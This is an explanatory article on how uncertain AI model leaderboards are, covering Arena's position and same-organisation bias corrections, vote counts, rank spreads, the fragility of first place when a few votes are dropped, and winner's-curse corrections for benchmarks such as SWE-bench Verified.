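A judge changes the ranking when it favours some models over others. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B, for instance, ranked itself joint first, although the panel as a whole ranked it last. A judge that was equally generous to every model would raise all the scores without changing the ranking.

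Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers and their average biases cancel. This requires no more verdicts than using a single judge. With five verdicts per question, a single randomly chosen judge disagreed with the full panel about the winner in 51% of repeated samples. Choosing a judge at random for each answer lowered this to 33%, and rotation lowered it to 20%. None of these methods removes a bias that all five judges share.

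*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a similar pattern in safety ratings. Three AI judges rated 141 responses, and differences involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average rating. Compared with one judge and one prompt, using three judges and three versions of the judging prompt halved the standard error at nine times the cost. A design at 120 times the cost reduced it by only another 5%.

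### Which side, and which conversation came before

The order in which answers are shown can affect an AI judge's verdict. Wang and Deng trained a small model to judge pairs of dashboards, and it chose the same dashboard only 83.8% of the time when they reversed the order. The dashboard shown first won 42.9% of comparisons. When they added a copy of every training example with the order reversed, consistency rose to 93.9% and the first dashboard's share of wins rose to 51.0%.

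A human voter can't judge the same pair afresh in the opposite order, so a voting site has to randomise the sides, model the bias, or both. In March 2026, Arena began inserting battles between two randomly chosen models into 10% of direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model. It models the bias in these battles. Arena began counting their votes on 12 May and said it would gradually add those collected since March.

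Besides the bias towards the left-hand answer, Arena found that visitors favoured models from the same organisation as the model they had been talking to. The Bradley–Terry fit now has a term for each bias. In simplified form,

log-odds that the left answer wins = strength of left model − strength of right model + position effect + same-organisation effect

The same-organisation effect is positive if the left model shares the organisation, negative if the right one does, and zero if both or neither do. The fit estimates both effects together with the models' strengths, so a win due partly to position raises a model's estimated strength less.

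Arena's announcement doesn't give the size of either effect, but even a small one would matter. If the left-hand answer won 52% of battles between equal models, its position would give it a 14-point advantage in Arena score, nearly three times Carbon's lead over Argon on 18 November.

If models are assigned to sides at random, the position bias would largely cancel out over thousands of battles, even without a correction. The same-organisation bias would remain, because a company whose models are popular in direct chats would benefit more often. It is debatable whether all of this advantage is bias, since some visitors may have chosen a company's model because they like how it writes, and would vote for its style in any battle. The correction removes the effect of that preference, along with any advantage a model gets from continuing a conversation in a familiar style.

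The additional votes narrow the confidence intervals, but they also change what the leaderboard measures. According to Arena, direct battles follow earlier conversation and tend to involve longer and harder prompts, more coding and more detailed instructions. A model that is better at code than at small talk would score higher after the change without having improved.

### A strategy game with few matches

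Age of LLM is a strategy game in which two models build mines and armies on a small map, exchange messages, and try to destroy each other's base. Its design leaves much more to chance than Arena's does. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) reports 54 matches among 15 models, with 3 to 15 matches per model. Models faced different mixes of opponents. Each match used a new random map, and Ricci did not systematically replay pairings with sides swapped. The models' moves were also partly random, so even a match on the same map could have gone differently. The rules changed several times while Ricci collected the results.

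GPT-5.5 finished first with seven wins and no losses. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 59% to 100%. A model with an even chance in every match would have a 1 in 128 chance of winning all seven, so the record is good evidence that GPT-5.5 is better than average, but weak evidence that it is the best. A Bradley–Terry fit adjusts for differences in opponents' strength but can't compensate for having so few matches, and the intervals of the top three models all overlap.

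Ricci could identify who moved first in 53 decided matches, and that player won 24 of them, or 45%. Ricci concludes that moving first gives no advantage, but the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so a substantial advantage or disadvantage is still possible.

Ricci presents the ranking as preliminary and recommends at least 20 matches per pairing, with sides swapped. For 15 models, that would mean 2,100 matches, about 39 times as many as Ricci had. Each model would play 280 matches, enough to estimate its overall win rate to within about 6 percentage points, but the win rate within any one pairing would still be uncertain by about 22 points.

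### Removing the luck of the cards in poker

Poker tournaments between AI models use two stronger forms of variance reduction. The simpler one is duplicate poker, where players play the same deals twice and swap cards and seats in between. A player who gets a pair of aces in the first round plays against them in the second, so good cards help both sides equally.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this format for a two-player poker tournament among ten models on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. Each pair played 10,000 deals twice, for a total of 900,000 hands. In the equivalent chess tournament, each pair played 40 games, and each model played white in half of them.

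Duplicate deals don't remove all the luck. The matches ran in blocks of 100 hands, and the models could see earlier hands in the block and adjust to their opponent, so a difference in one hand could change how they played later hands, even with the same cards. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore treated each block, rather than each hand, as an independent unit when calculating confidence intervals.

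GPT-5.2 was clearly first, with an average gain of 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.) Some of the other rankings were still uncertain after about 180,000 hands per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 17.6 and 12.8 big blinds per 100 hands, and their estimated ranges overlapped slightly. So did the ranges of three of the four models that lost money.

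The other method, AIVAT, estimates how much luck affected each hand and subtracts it. It uses a near-optimal poker program to calculate the expected winnings before and after an event such as the deal of a card:

adjusted result = actual result − sum of the changes in expected result due to chance

Suppose a player has an 80% chance of winning a 100-chip pot before the last card is dealt, but loses when it is dealt. The player's expected share falls from 80 chips to 0, a change of −80. Subtracting that change from the actual result of 0 credits the player with 80 chips.

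Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) report in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* that AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to a third, so a match needs only about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports a larger effect, a 30-fold reduction in variance compared with raw duplicate results. It estimates that playing 150,000 hands with a leading model would cost between $10,500 and $45,000, so needing fewer hands saves money.

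Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands against their own poker program. GPT-5.3 lost an average of 16 big blinds per 100 hands and GPT-5.4 lost 17.8, both at their highest reasoning setting. The stated errors were 3 and 3.7, so even with the adjustment, it is unclear which model played better.

Arena can't copy this method directly, because no program can calculate how much a visitor's prompt helped a model the way a poker program can calculate how much a card helped a player. An AI model that predicted votes well might serve as a rough substitute.

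### How many votes a 10-point gap needs

On the Arena scale, a model with a 10-point lead should win 51.44% of its decisive battles against the other model. To find out whether it is really ahead, we have to distinguish 51.44% from 50%. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is 0.5/√n after n votes. For the expected lead to equal 1.96 standard errors,

n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.0144)² ≈ 4,600

With 4,600 votes, however, the test would detect the lead only about half the time. In half of all repetitions, the observed lead would by chance be smaller than the true one and miss the threshold. An 80% chance of detection requires a true lead of 2.8 standard errors, which takes about 9,500 votes.

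| True gap in Arena score | Votes for an expected lead of 1.96 standard errors | Votes for an 80% chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 464,000 | 948,000 |
| 5 points | 18,600 | 37,900 |
| 10 points | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 20 points | 1,160 | 2,370 |
| 50 points | 185 | 380 |

Detecting a one-point lead, like the one in the software category on 22 November, would take nearly a million votes.

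The 4,600 votes must be direct votes between the two models, and ties don't count. If 23% of battles end in ties, 4,600 decisive votes require about 6,000 battles between the pair. A site that drew pairs evenly from 100 models would pick any given pair once in 4,950 battles on average, so it would need about 23 million battles in total to collect those votes, even without ties.

Arena therefore relies mostly on indirect evidence, comparing two models through their results against others. This takes more votes than a direct comparison for the same precision, because the difference between two scores contains the errors of both. If the opponents are about as strong as the two models and their scores are already known, each model needs about 9,300 votes for a 10-point gap to equal 1.96 standard errors, and about 19,000 for an 80% chance of detecting it. The first entry on the 18 November board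 without ties had 3,309 votes.

The calculation also assumes that the votes are independent, which is less true when many comparisons use the same prompt. Wang and Deng's main leaderboard has 3,325 comparisons but only 120 tasks, so they calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks. If they treated every comparison as independent, the intervals would not account for the luck involved in choosing those tasks.

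### What more votes cannot fix

More votes can't remove an error that all the votes share, such as voters' preference for long answers or an AI judge's preference for its own style. If s is the standard error from sampling and b is the typical size of the shared error, the total error is √(s² + b²), and more votes reduce only s.

As a result, confidence intervals can become less reliable as the data grow. Suppose the shared error in a score has a standard deviation of 5 Arena points. An entry with a published margin of ±13 has a sampling error of 6.6 points, and its 95% interval would contain the true score about 88% of the time. An entry with a margin of ±4 has a sampling error of 2 points, and its interval would contain the true score about 53% of the time. The second estimate is still more accurate, but its interval overstates the accuracy by much more.

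Messing found this pattern in Chatbot Arena battles judged by AI models. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of battles grew, because they ignored differences between judges and judging prompts. Intervals that accounted for those differences contained the true value about 95% of the time. Using a small pilot study to choose judges and prompts also raised agreement with the human voters by 5.5 percentage points per battle.

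Other problems depend on which votes a site collects. More votes on the same entry can reduce the winner's curse, and Arena argues that new votes soon remove it. But if one model is better at code and another at poetry, more votes will only give a more precise measure of their average performance on the site's current mix of prompts.

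## How certain the order is

An error in score shifts an entry's rank more where the board is more crowded. On the Arena board without ties from 18 November 2026, the first ten entries span 36 points, so an error of five points moves an entry there by about one place. Around 40th place, where there are about two entries per point, the same error moves an entry by about ten places. Ranks also become less certain as a board fills up, even if the scores stay equally precise.

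### Arena's rank spread

Arena calculates the rank spread from the ends of the confidence intervals:

best rank = 1 + number of entries whose lower end is above this entry's upper end

worst rank = 1 + number of other entries whose upper end is above this entry's lower end

A Google model, probably Gemini 4 Carbon, leads the November board with 1,550 ± 13 points, an interval of 1,537 to 1,563. No other entry's interval lies entirely above this one, so the leader's best rank is 1. Two other entries have intervals that reach above 1,537, to 1,554 and 1,541, so the leader's worst rank is 3. The fourth entry's interval reaches only 1,534.

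| Rank | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,550 ± 13 | 1,537 to 1,563 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | 1,547 ± 7 | 1,540 to 1,554 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 1,533 ± 8 | 1,525 to 1,541 | 1 to 7 |
| 4 | 1,526 ± 8 | 1,518 to 1,534 | 3 to 11 |
| 24 | 1,499 ± 13 | 1,486 to 1,512 | 9 to 48 |

The leader and the 24th entry have the same margin of error, but the leader's rank spread covers 3 ranks and the 24th entry's covers 40. When there are few votes, even first place can be very uncertain. On Arena's French board of December 2025, the first entry had 1,503 ± 47 points from 179 votes, and its rank spread ran from 1st to 38th.

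Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a safer test for a tie than checking whether their rank spreads overlap, which is the test Arena describes. On the November board, the rank spreads of the first and fourth entries both include third place, so Arena's description would make them tied. But the leader's whole interval lies above the fourth entry's, and the leader is better under Arena's ranking rule.

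### Where the rule is too strict

Arena describes the worst rank as a pessimistic case, in which the entry's true score is at the bottom of its interval and every other true score is at the top. For a single pair this is too pessimistic, because two independent errors seldom reach opposite extremes together. If the margins of error are m₁ and m₂, the two conditions are

intervals do not overlap: gap > m₁ + m₂

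difference is significant at the 5% level: gap > √(m₁² + m₂²)

The leader is 17 points ahead of the third entry. Their margins of error, 13 and 8 points, add up to 21, so their intervals overlap and the third entry could still be better according to the rank spread. But the margin of error for the difference is √(13² + 8²), or 15.3 points, which is less than 17, so the leader is ahead by a direct test. When two entries have equal margins, the gap needed to keep their intervals from overlapping is 41% larger than the gap needed to pass the direct test.

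Requiring that intervals not overlap is an even stricter rule when two entries share errors, because shared errors cancel out of the difference. For this reason, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which ranks systems that work out the intended meaning of a word, uses paired tests for close comparisons. It reports more cases where the intervals did not overlap but the paired test failed to separate the systems than cases of the reverse. That is hard to explain, because the standard error of a difference cannot exceed the sum of the two standard errors.

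Two entries aren't necessarily equal just because a test finds no clear difference between them. On the November board, a direct test can't separate the fourth entry (1,526 ± 8) from the eighth (1,519 ± 5), or the eighth from the tenth (1,514 ± 6), but it does separate the fourth from the tenth. Calling the first two pairs tied would imply that the fourth and tenth are tied too, which contradicts the third result. For this reason, *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark of 32 systems that continue illustrated and narrated stories, does not group its entries into tied tiers. It tests all 496 pairs instead, with a correction for the number of tests.

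Many published gaps between models are small enough to be chance. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared each pair of five models on four tests from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available models by their accuracy on fixed tests. Of the 40 comparisons, 11 had too few questions to settle the order. In seven of the 40, the models were within two percentage points of each other. Under all four versions of the significance test, six of these seven gaps could be chance. The seventh was significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 under one version (p = 0.049) but not under another (p = 0.054).

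### Whether the leader is truly the best

The overlap rule can be too lenient for claiming that one model is the best. Each 95% interval misses the true score 5% of the time, so on a board of 421 entries, about 21 intervals will miss on average. When margins are equal, the overlap rule is strict enough to correct for about nine comparisons, but the leader has 420 rivals. We also chose the leader after seeing the results, and a model is more likely to come first when error has raised its score.

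*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measured how often the top-ranked model on a set of prompts is also the best model across the whole population of prompts. It drew new sets of prompts using data calibrated to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The winner on each set was also the best overall between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. Rankings in a simulated version of Chatbot Arena were similarly unstable.

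These percentages count a miss by a hundredth of a point the same as a miss by ten points. If 35 models were almost exactly equal, the best of them would come first only about 3% of the time, but a user who picked the winner would lose almost nothing. The percentages are strong evidence against "this model is the best" and much weaker evidence against "this is one of the best models".

The published margins allow a rough estimate of the chance that Arena's November leader is really the best model. Its lead over the second entry is 3 points, with a standard error of 7.5. If the errors are independent and every true score was equally plausible beforehand, the leader has about a 65% chance of being the best, and the second entry has nearly all of the remaining probability. This estimate takes the leader's score at face value, a problem that *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) addresses with rank probabilities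 and corrected scores.

### Multiple comparisons with the best

Instead of naming one winner, a leaderboard can publish a set of entries that contains the true best with 95% confidence. *The Leaderboard Lottery* builds such sets with a method called multiple comparisons with the best. A typical version tests each entry in turn:

1. Calculate how far the entry trails each rival, and divide each gap by its standard error.
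2. Keep the largest of these numbers, the entry's worst defeat.
3. Find out how bad the worst defeat could be by chance alone. To do so, apply the bootstrap to the prompts, keeping all the models' scores on a prompt together. For each resampled list, calculate how far each gap has moved from its original value, in standard errors, and record the largest movement in the rivals' favour. Use the value that 95% of the recorded movements stay below as the threshold.
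4. Drop the entry if its worst defeat exceeds the threshold. Otherwise keep it as a plausible winner.

The method works because only the test of the true best entry has to be right. That entry can trail a rival only by chance, and its largest deficit exceeds the threshold in about 5% of cases, so the set includes it about 95% of the time. The threshold has to allow for the number of rivals, but the method needs no further correction for testing every entry.

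Arena's visitors write their own prompts, so there is no common list to draw from, but the published margins allow an approximate calculation. With 420 rivals and independent errors, a cautious threshold is 3.67 standard errors. The third entry's largest deficit in standard errors is 2.6 (14 points), against the second, so it remains a plausible winner. The fourth trails the second by 3.9 standard errors (21 points) and narrowly drops out. Every entry below it drops out by a wider margin. The plausible winners are therefore the first three entries, the same three that the leader's rank spread covers.

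A set of three is small compared with those in *The Leaderboard Lottery*, where the 95% sets held between 8 and 35 models. In November, Arena's top three happened to be clearly separated from the rest, and the second entry had nearly 16,000 votes. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) applied another method to earlier Chatbot Arena data and found a set containing only one model. The uncertainty about first place therefore depends on the leaderboard and the date.

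How certain the order is also depends on which parts of the evaluation we imagine repeating. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, by Neuhof and Benjamini, found that rankings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, varied substantially from subject to subject. A model can be clearly first on a fixed mix of subjects and still have an uncertain rank if the mix could have been different.

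### Looking at the board every day

A 95% interval has a 5% error rate if someone computes it once, after a number of votes or questions fixed in advance. But people check leaderboards continually, and each check is another chance for some interval to be wrong. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their rank intervals 200 times as results came in. The intervals had a nominal error rate of 5%, but in 30% to 51% of runs they wrongly ranked one model above another at least once.

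A company that announces first place on the day its model reaches the top has, in effect, picked a date that favors it. A lead that seemed significant on that day is weaker evidence than the same lead on a date fixed beforehand.

Khosravi and Huo propose rank intervals that stay valid no matter how often people check the results. For each ordered pair of models, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each question that model A will score higher than model B. If A is no better than B, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The method considers every possible ordering of the models and discards an ordering once the gamblers who bet against it hold 20 units on average. A model's possible ranks are those it has in the remaining orderings.

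Eight models have 545,835 possible orderings, counting ties, so the method needs shortcuts for larger leaderboards. It also requires every model to answer the same questions, so it can't be used on head-to-head battles. Khosravi and Huo cite separate work by Gu and colleagues that offers similar protection for battles.

### Dropping a handful of votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, rankings, tested certainty in another way. They looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the model in first place. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they used an approximation:

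1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, and pair the leader with each rival, starting with the closest.
2. For each vote, estimate how much the gap between the two would change without it. The estimate comes from the slope of the fitted scores as the vote's weight changes, so it doesn't require a new fit.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Fit the model again without them and check whether the order has changed.

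Because the last step is exact, every reported reversal is real, but the search may miss smaller sets of votes that would also reverse the order.

Removing two votes (0.003%) from a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed which model ranked first. GPT-4-0125-preview had been first and GPT-4-1106-preview second. The second-place model had lost one battle to Vicuna-13b, ranked 43rd, and another to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th, and without those two defeats it came first. Such upsets affect scores the most because a vote's effect depends on how far the result is from the predicted probability. Losing to a model that the loser was expected to beat 95% of the time lowers its score nearly twice as much as losing to an equal.

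GPT-5.1, used as an AI judge, rated both votes as untypical of what most users would prefer. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told The Decoder that the visitors may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention (*Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*). Deleting the two votes would make the ranking fairer only if the site applied the same standard to odd defeats of every other model.

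Huang and colleagues repeated the test with ranks based on confidence intervals, where a model ranks first if no other model's interval lies entirely above its own, so several models can tie. They counted the result as changed if any model joined or left the group tied for first.

| Data | Votes or games | Removed to change the top score | Removed to change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
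| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) | Not tested |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.52%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 92 (2.74%) |

Using intervals usually makes the result harder to change, but not always. In Search Arena, changing the top group took fewer votes than changing which model had the top score, because another model was just short of joining the group. In Chatbot Arena, removing 29 votes also added one model to the top group, a much smaller change than replacing the leader.

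### Why a near-tie has to flip

One explanation for the two-vote result is that the two GPT-4 versions were almost level, so any small change could reverse their order. Huang and colleagues found that closer scores are easier to reverse. Another of their experiments allows an estimate of how close these two versions were.

In each of 100 trials, researchers removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes. The leader stayed first in 77 of them. Removing a random 1% moves a score by about a tenth of its standard error, so a lead that disappears in nearly a quarter of trials must be only about 0.07 standard errors. A lead of that size gives the leader roughly a 53% chance of actually being better. An ordinary significance test would have found no evidence of a difference. In every other data set the researchers tested, including the NBA games, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials.

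Random deletion, like sampling error, affects votes for both sides, while worst-case deletion removes only votes that favour one side. The worst-case test can show that a conclusion depends on a few unusual votes, and unlike ordinary confidence intervals, it doesn't assume that votes are independent. But it can't give the probability that a ranking is wrong.

The percentages also look more alarming than they are, because the share of votes needed to reverse a just-significant lead shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose two models meet 10,000 times and one wins 5,098 battles, a lead of 196 that is just significant at the 5% level. Removing 197 of the winner's votes, about 2% of the total, reverses the result. With a million battles, a just-significant lead is 1,960 votes, and removing 0.2% reverses it, although the evidence for the better model is equally strong. A just-significant lead in a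 two-model contest with 57,477 votes would fail the 1% standard that Huang and colleagues used for a robust ranking.

On a board with dozens of models, the share is even smaller because most votes involve neither of the leaders. The Chatbot Arena data cover 64 models, averaging about 1,800 battles each. A few dozen well-chosen votes, less than 0.1% of the total, can move an average entry by its full margin of error.

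This also affects the comparison with MT-Bench, the most robust data set in the table. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and 80 carefully written questions may be the reason. But MT-Bench also has only six models and far fewer votes, both of which raise the percentage needed for a reversal, and the data can't separate these explanations.

### Flipped votes, added votes and missing models

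Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test beyond dropping votes to reversing them, adding new ones and removing whole models. On the same Chatbot Arena data, the first-placed model changed after 3 reversals, 5 deletions or 9 additions. Reversing a vote has the combined effect of deleting it and adding one for the other model. Huang and colleagues needed only two deletions, which suggests that five was not the minimum, unless the two studies prepared the data differently.

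Oyarhoseini and colleagues also set a harder target, in which the lower of two neighbours must rise until its interval lies entirely above the other's. For 22nd and 23rd place, this took 19 deletions, while reversing their order took 2. Across seven data sets, the harder target took about 13 times as many changes on average as reversing the order.

The order as a whole was much more stable than first place. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and falls as more pairs swap. After 30 reversals chosen to do as much damage as possible, τ was still about 0.985, which for 64 models means that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs had changed order. Thirty random changes had almost no effect.

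Removing a model changed the order more than a few votes did. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. This is a far larger change to the data, but it happens in practice when a site retires a model.

Their estimates become less reliable as the number of changes grows, and their intervals don't account for judges' biases or any dependence between votes on similar prompts. They suggest using the method as a warning system. If a few votes decide a rank, the site could collect more battles between the affected models or delay the update.

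### Eleven competitors and fifty matches

The uncertainty is much greater in small arenas. *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had AI coding agents test each other. One agent adds a feature to a real software project and hides a bug in it. The other reviews the code without knowing there is a bug, and wins the turn if its corrected version passes every test. Each match has 30 turns, and each agent plays each role for 15 of them. Eleven competitors, each a model paired with agent software, played 50 matches. Ten of them all played one another, and Gemini 3.1 Pro joined later for five matches.

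GPT-5.5 with the Codex software came first, with a Bradley–Terry strength of +2.82, and Gemini came last, with −4.55. Minn and colleagues describe the top six as "a broad leading group". Strengths in this group fall from +2.82 to +1.19 in steps of about 0.3.

Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, no competitor is significantly ahead of the next one down at the 95% level. The widest gap between neighbours is 1.90, between Qwen 3.7 Max and Claude Opus 4.8 with the Claude Code software. That would be 330 points on Arena's scale, but it is only about 1.3 standard errors because each played just nine or ten matches. The formula somewhat overstates the error because it doesn't account for draws. Even so, reversing one or two match results would have left these two roughly level.

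Part of the problem is that the ranking uses only who won each match, not the score. DeepSeek V4 Pro won a larger share of its turns than Kimi K2.7 Code in both roles, 18.5% to 15.6% when hiding bugs and 91.9% to 90.4% when repairing them. Kimi still ranks higher because it drew one more match and lost one fewer.

In a smaller tournament, Minn and colleagues ran the same three models with three kinds of agent software. The winning software had a strength of +0.73, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to +5.56. The interval for the last-placed software ran from −3.83 to +0.65, so even the intervals for first and last place overlapped.

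## Why the top score tends to be inflated

The top score tends to overstate the entry's true value because the leader is chosen for having the highest score, and good luck raises scores. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most. A confidence interval doesn't account for this effect because it describes an entry that someone picked before seeing the votes.

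This selection can happen twice on an AI leaderboard. A developer may test several private variants of a model and release the one that scores best. The leaderboard then sorts the released models by score. Both steps favour lucky scores, but readers can't see the first one.

### The best of 27 equal variants

Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good variants of a model, and each competes in separate battles. Each score is the same true value plus a chance error that is as likely to be negative as positive. The highest score falls below the true value only if all 27 scores do, which has a chance of 1 in 2²⁷, or about 1 in 134 million.

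If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard errors too high. The usual 95% interval around it contains the true value only about half the time, because the chance that all 27 errors stay below 1.96 standard errors is 0.975²⁷, or 50%.

On the Arena scale, a model's score has a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes against well-matched opponents. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000.

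| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

The excess grows slowly once a developer has tested about a dozen variants. Going from 27 to 50 variants adds only a quarter of a standard error to it, while tripling the votes for each variant cuts it by about 40%.

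### When the leaderboard sorts its entries

Sorting models by score also inflates the top score, even if no developer has tested anything in private. The inflation is greatest when the models are close in capability, because luck can then decide which one comes first.

On the November board without ties, the first two entries scored 1,550 ± 13 and 1,547 ± 7 points. If they were equally good, the leader's score would be about 3 points too high on average. The excess would average 4.7 points if the entry with the wider margin of error led, as it did on this board, and 1.4 points if the other led. A new model that takes the lead with few votes therefore deserves a larger discount than an established one.

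Shrinkage can correct for this, but it usually requires an assumption about how skill is distributed. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu and colleagues avoid that assumption by rerunning the competition on resampled tasks. Their method works on tests where every model attempts the same tasks:

1. Take a bootstrap sample of the tasks, but draw fewer than the test contains. For a test of 500 tasks, the method draws 268.
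2. Rank the models on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the model that comes first and subtract its score on the full test from its score on the drawn tasks. The difference shows how much luck in the draw helped it win.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
5. Scale the average down, because a smaller set of tasks is noisier than the full test. With 268 tasks out of 500, the factor is √(268/500), or 0.73.

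The result is the estimated inflation of first place. The same steps give a correction for every other rank.

Two equally good models rarely get exactly the same score. An ordinary bootstrap would treat the chance gap between them as real, so the model that was lucky on the original test would win too many of the reruns. Drawing fewer tasks in each rerun adds enough noise to hide these gaps but not large ones.

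Xu and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, using February 2026 results for 173 entries on 500 software tasks. Two entries shared first place with 79.2%, or 396 tasks solved. The method lowers both scores to 78.3%, a reduction of between four and five tasks.

The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the reruns, and the third entry, which scored 78.8%, came first in 26.4%. For each entry, Xu and colleagues calculate a range of ranks that covers at least 80% of the reruns. They then group entries into tiers, going down the board and starting a new tier when an entry's range doesn't overlap with every range in the current one. Both leaders have a range of 1st to 6th, and 13 entries share the top tier.

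The size of that tier depends on the 80% setting. It would hold 24 entries at 95% and 29 at 99%. An entry can also belong to the top tier without having a realistic chance of being the best.

The 0.9-point correction is about half the 1.8-point standard error of a single score. With thirteen equally good entries and independent errors, the top score would be inflated by about 3 points. The correction is smaller partly because the entries differ in ability, and partly because they attempt the same tasks, so some of the luck cancels out when they are compared.

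### Records smaller than the inflation

During 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times. The median gain was 0.8 points, or four tasks, and seven of the 13 gains were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a claim to a new record needs a lead larger than the inflation.

This is a useful warning, but the comparison is rough. It applies one estimate from February 2026 to every record of the previous year. The old record-holder's score was also inflated, so some of the inflation cancels out of the gain. A paired test between the old and new leaders would check any one record better.

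The method's corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. Seven corrections were larger than one point, and 12 benchmarks had more than one model in the top tier. The table shows five of the 14 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected top score | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
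| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The two largest corrections are for the tests with only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks, as does halving a margin of error.

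### Does the correction work?

Xu and colleagues tested the method by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half at random. They ranked the models on one half, corrected the scores, and checked them against the other half, which had played no part in choosing the winner. Across 200 splits of each benchmark, the winner's average error fell from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The errors at the next four ranks fell by about half. Half a benchmark produces about 1.4 times as much inflation as a whole one, so these errors are larger than those on the published leaderboards.

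In 100 simulated benchmarks that resembled SWE-bench Verified and had known true scores, the winner's score was on average 1.41 points too high before the correction and 0.21 points after it. The typical error of an individual winner's score fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because the correction removes most of the bias that winners share but can't measure how lucky a particular winner was.

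The size of the correction is also somewhat uncertain. In a separate check on SWE-bench Verified, it ranged from 1.12 to 1.20 points, depending on how the resampling treated tasks from the same software project. The method can overcorrect when the true gaps between models are about as large as the noise.

These results all come from scored tasks, and the figures don't carry over to Arena, which has no common list of tasks to resample. The nearest equivalent there would be to resample battles and refit the Bradley–Terry model. Resampling tasks also treats the recorded answers as fixed, so it leaves out the chance variation in a model's answers to the same task.

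### Private variants on Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated how developers tested unreleased models on what was then Chatbot Arena. From January to March 2025, they ran a script that started battles on the site and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. Based on the answers, they attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta's 27 appeared in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and it had another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. The paper's conference abstract adds that the developer with 27 variants made one model public, which ranked second.

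Models do not always identify themselves correctly. Some of Arena's experimental systems named OpenAI or Google as their maker, and Singh and colleagues reassigned them by hand. Seven of the 27 attributions to Meta are based on four or fewer answers. In its published reply, Arena disputes several of the paper's claims, but not this count.

Both sides had a commercial interest in the argument. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and disclosed this. Arena sells evaluations to AI developers.

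Singh and colleagues object to letting developers test many variants privately and publish only the best score. That score is a maximum, whereas a rival with one submission gets an ordinary score, and the Bradley–Terry fit treats the two alike. Singh and colleagues prove that the expected maximum is higher than the expected score of one variant whenever scores vary at all. In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. The paper's summary of findings gives about 100 points for 10 variants, which is inconsistent with the 50-point figure.

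In March 2025 they also ran an experiment on the real site, submitting two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of roughly 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. In a second test, two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

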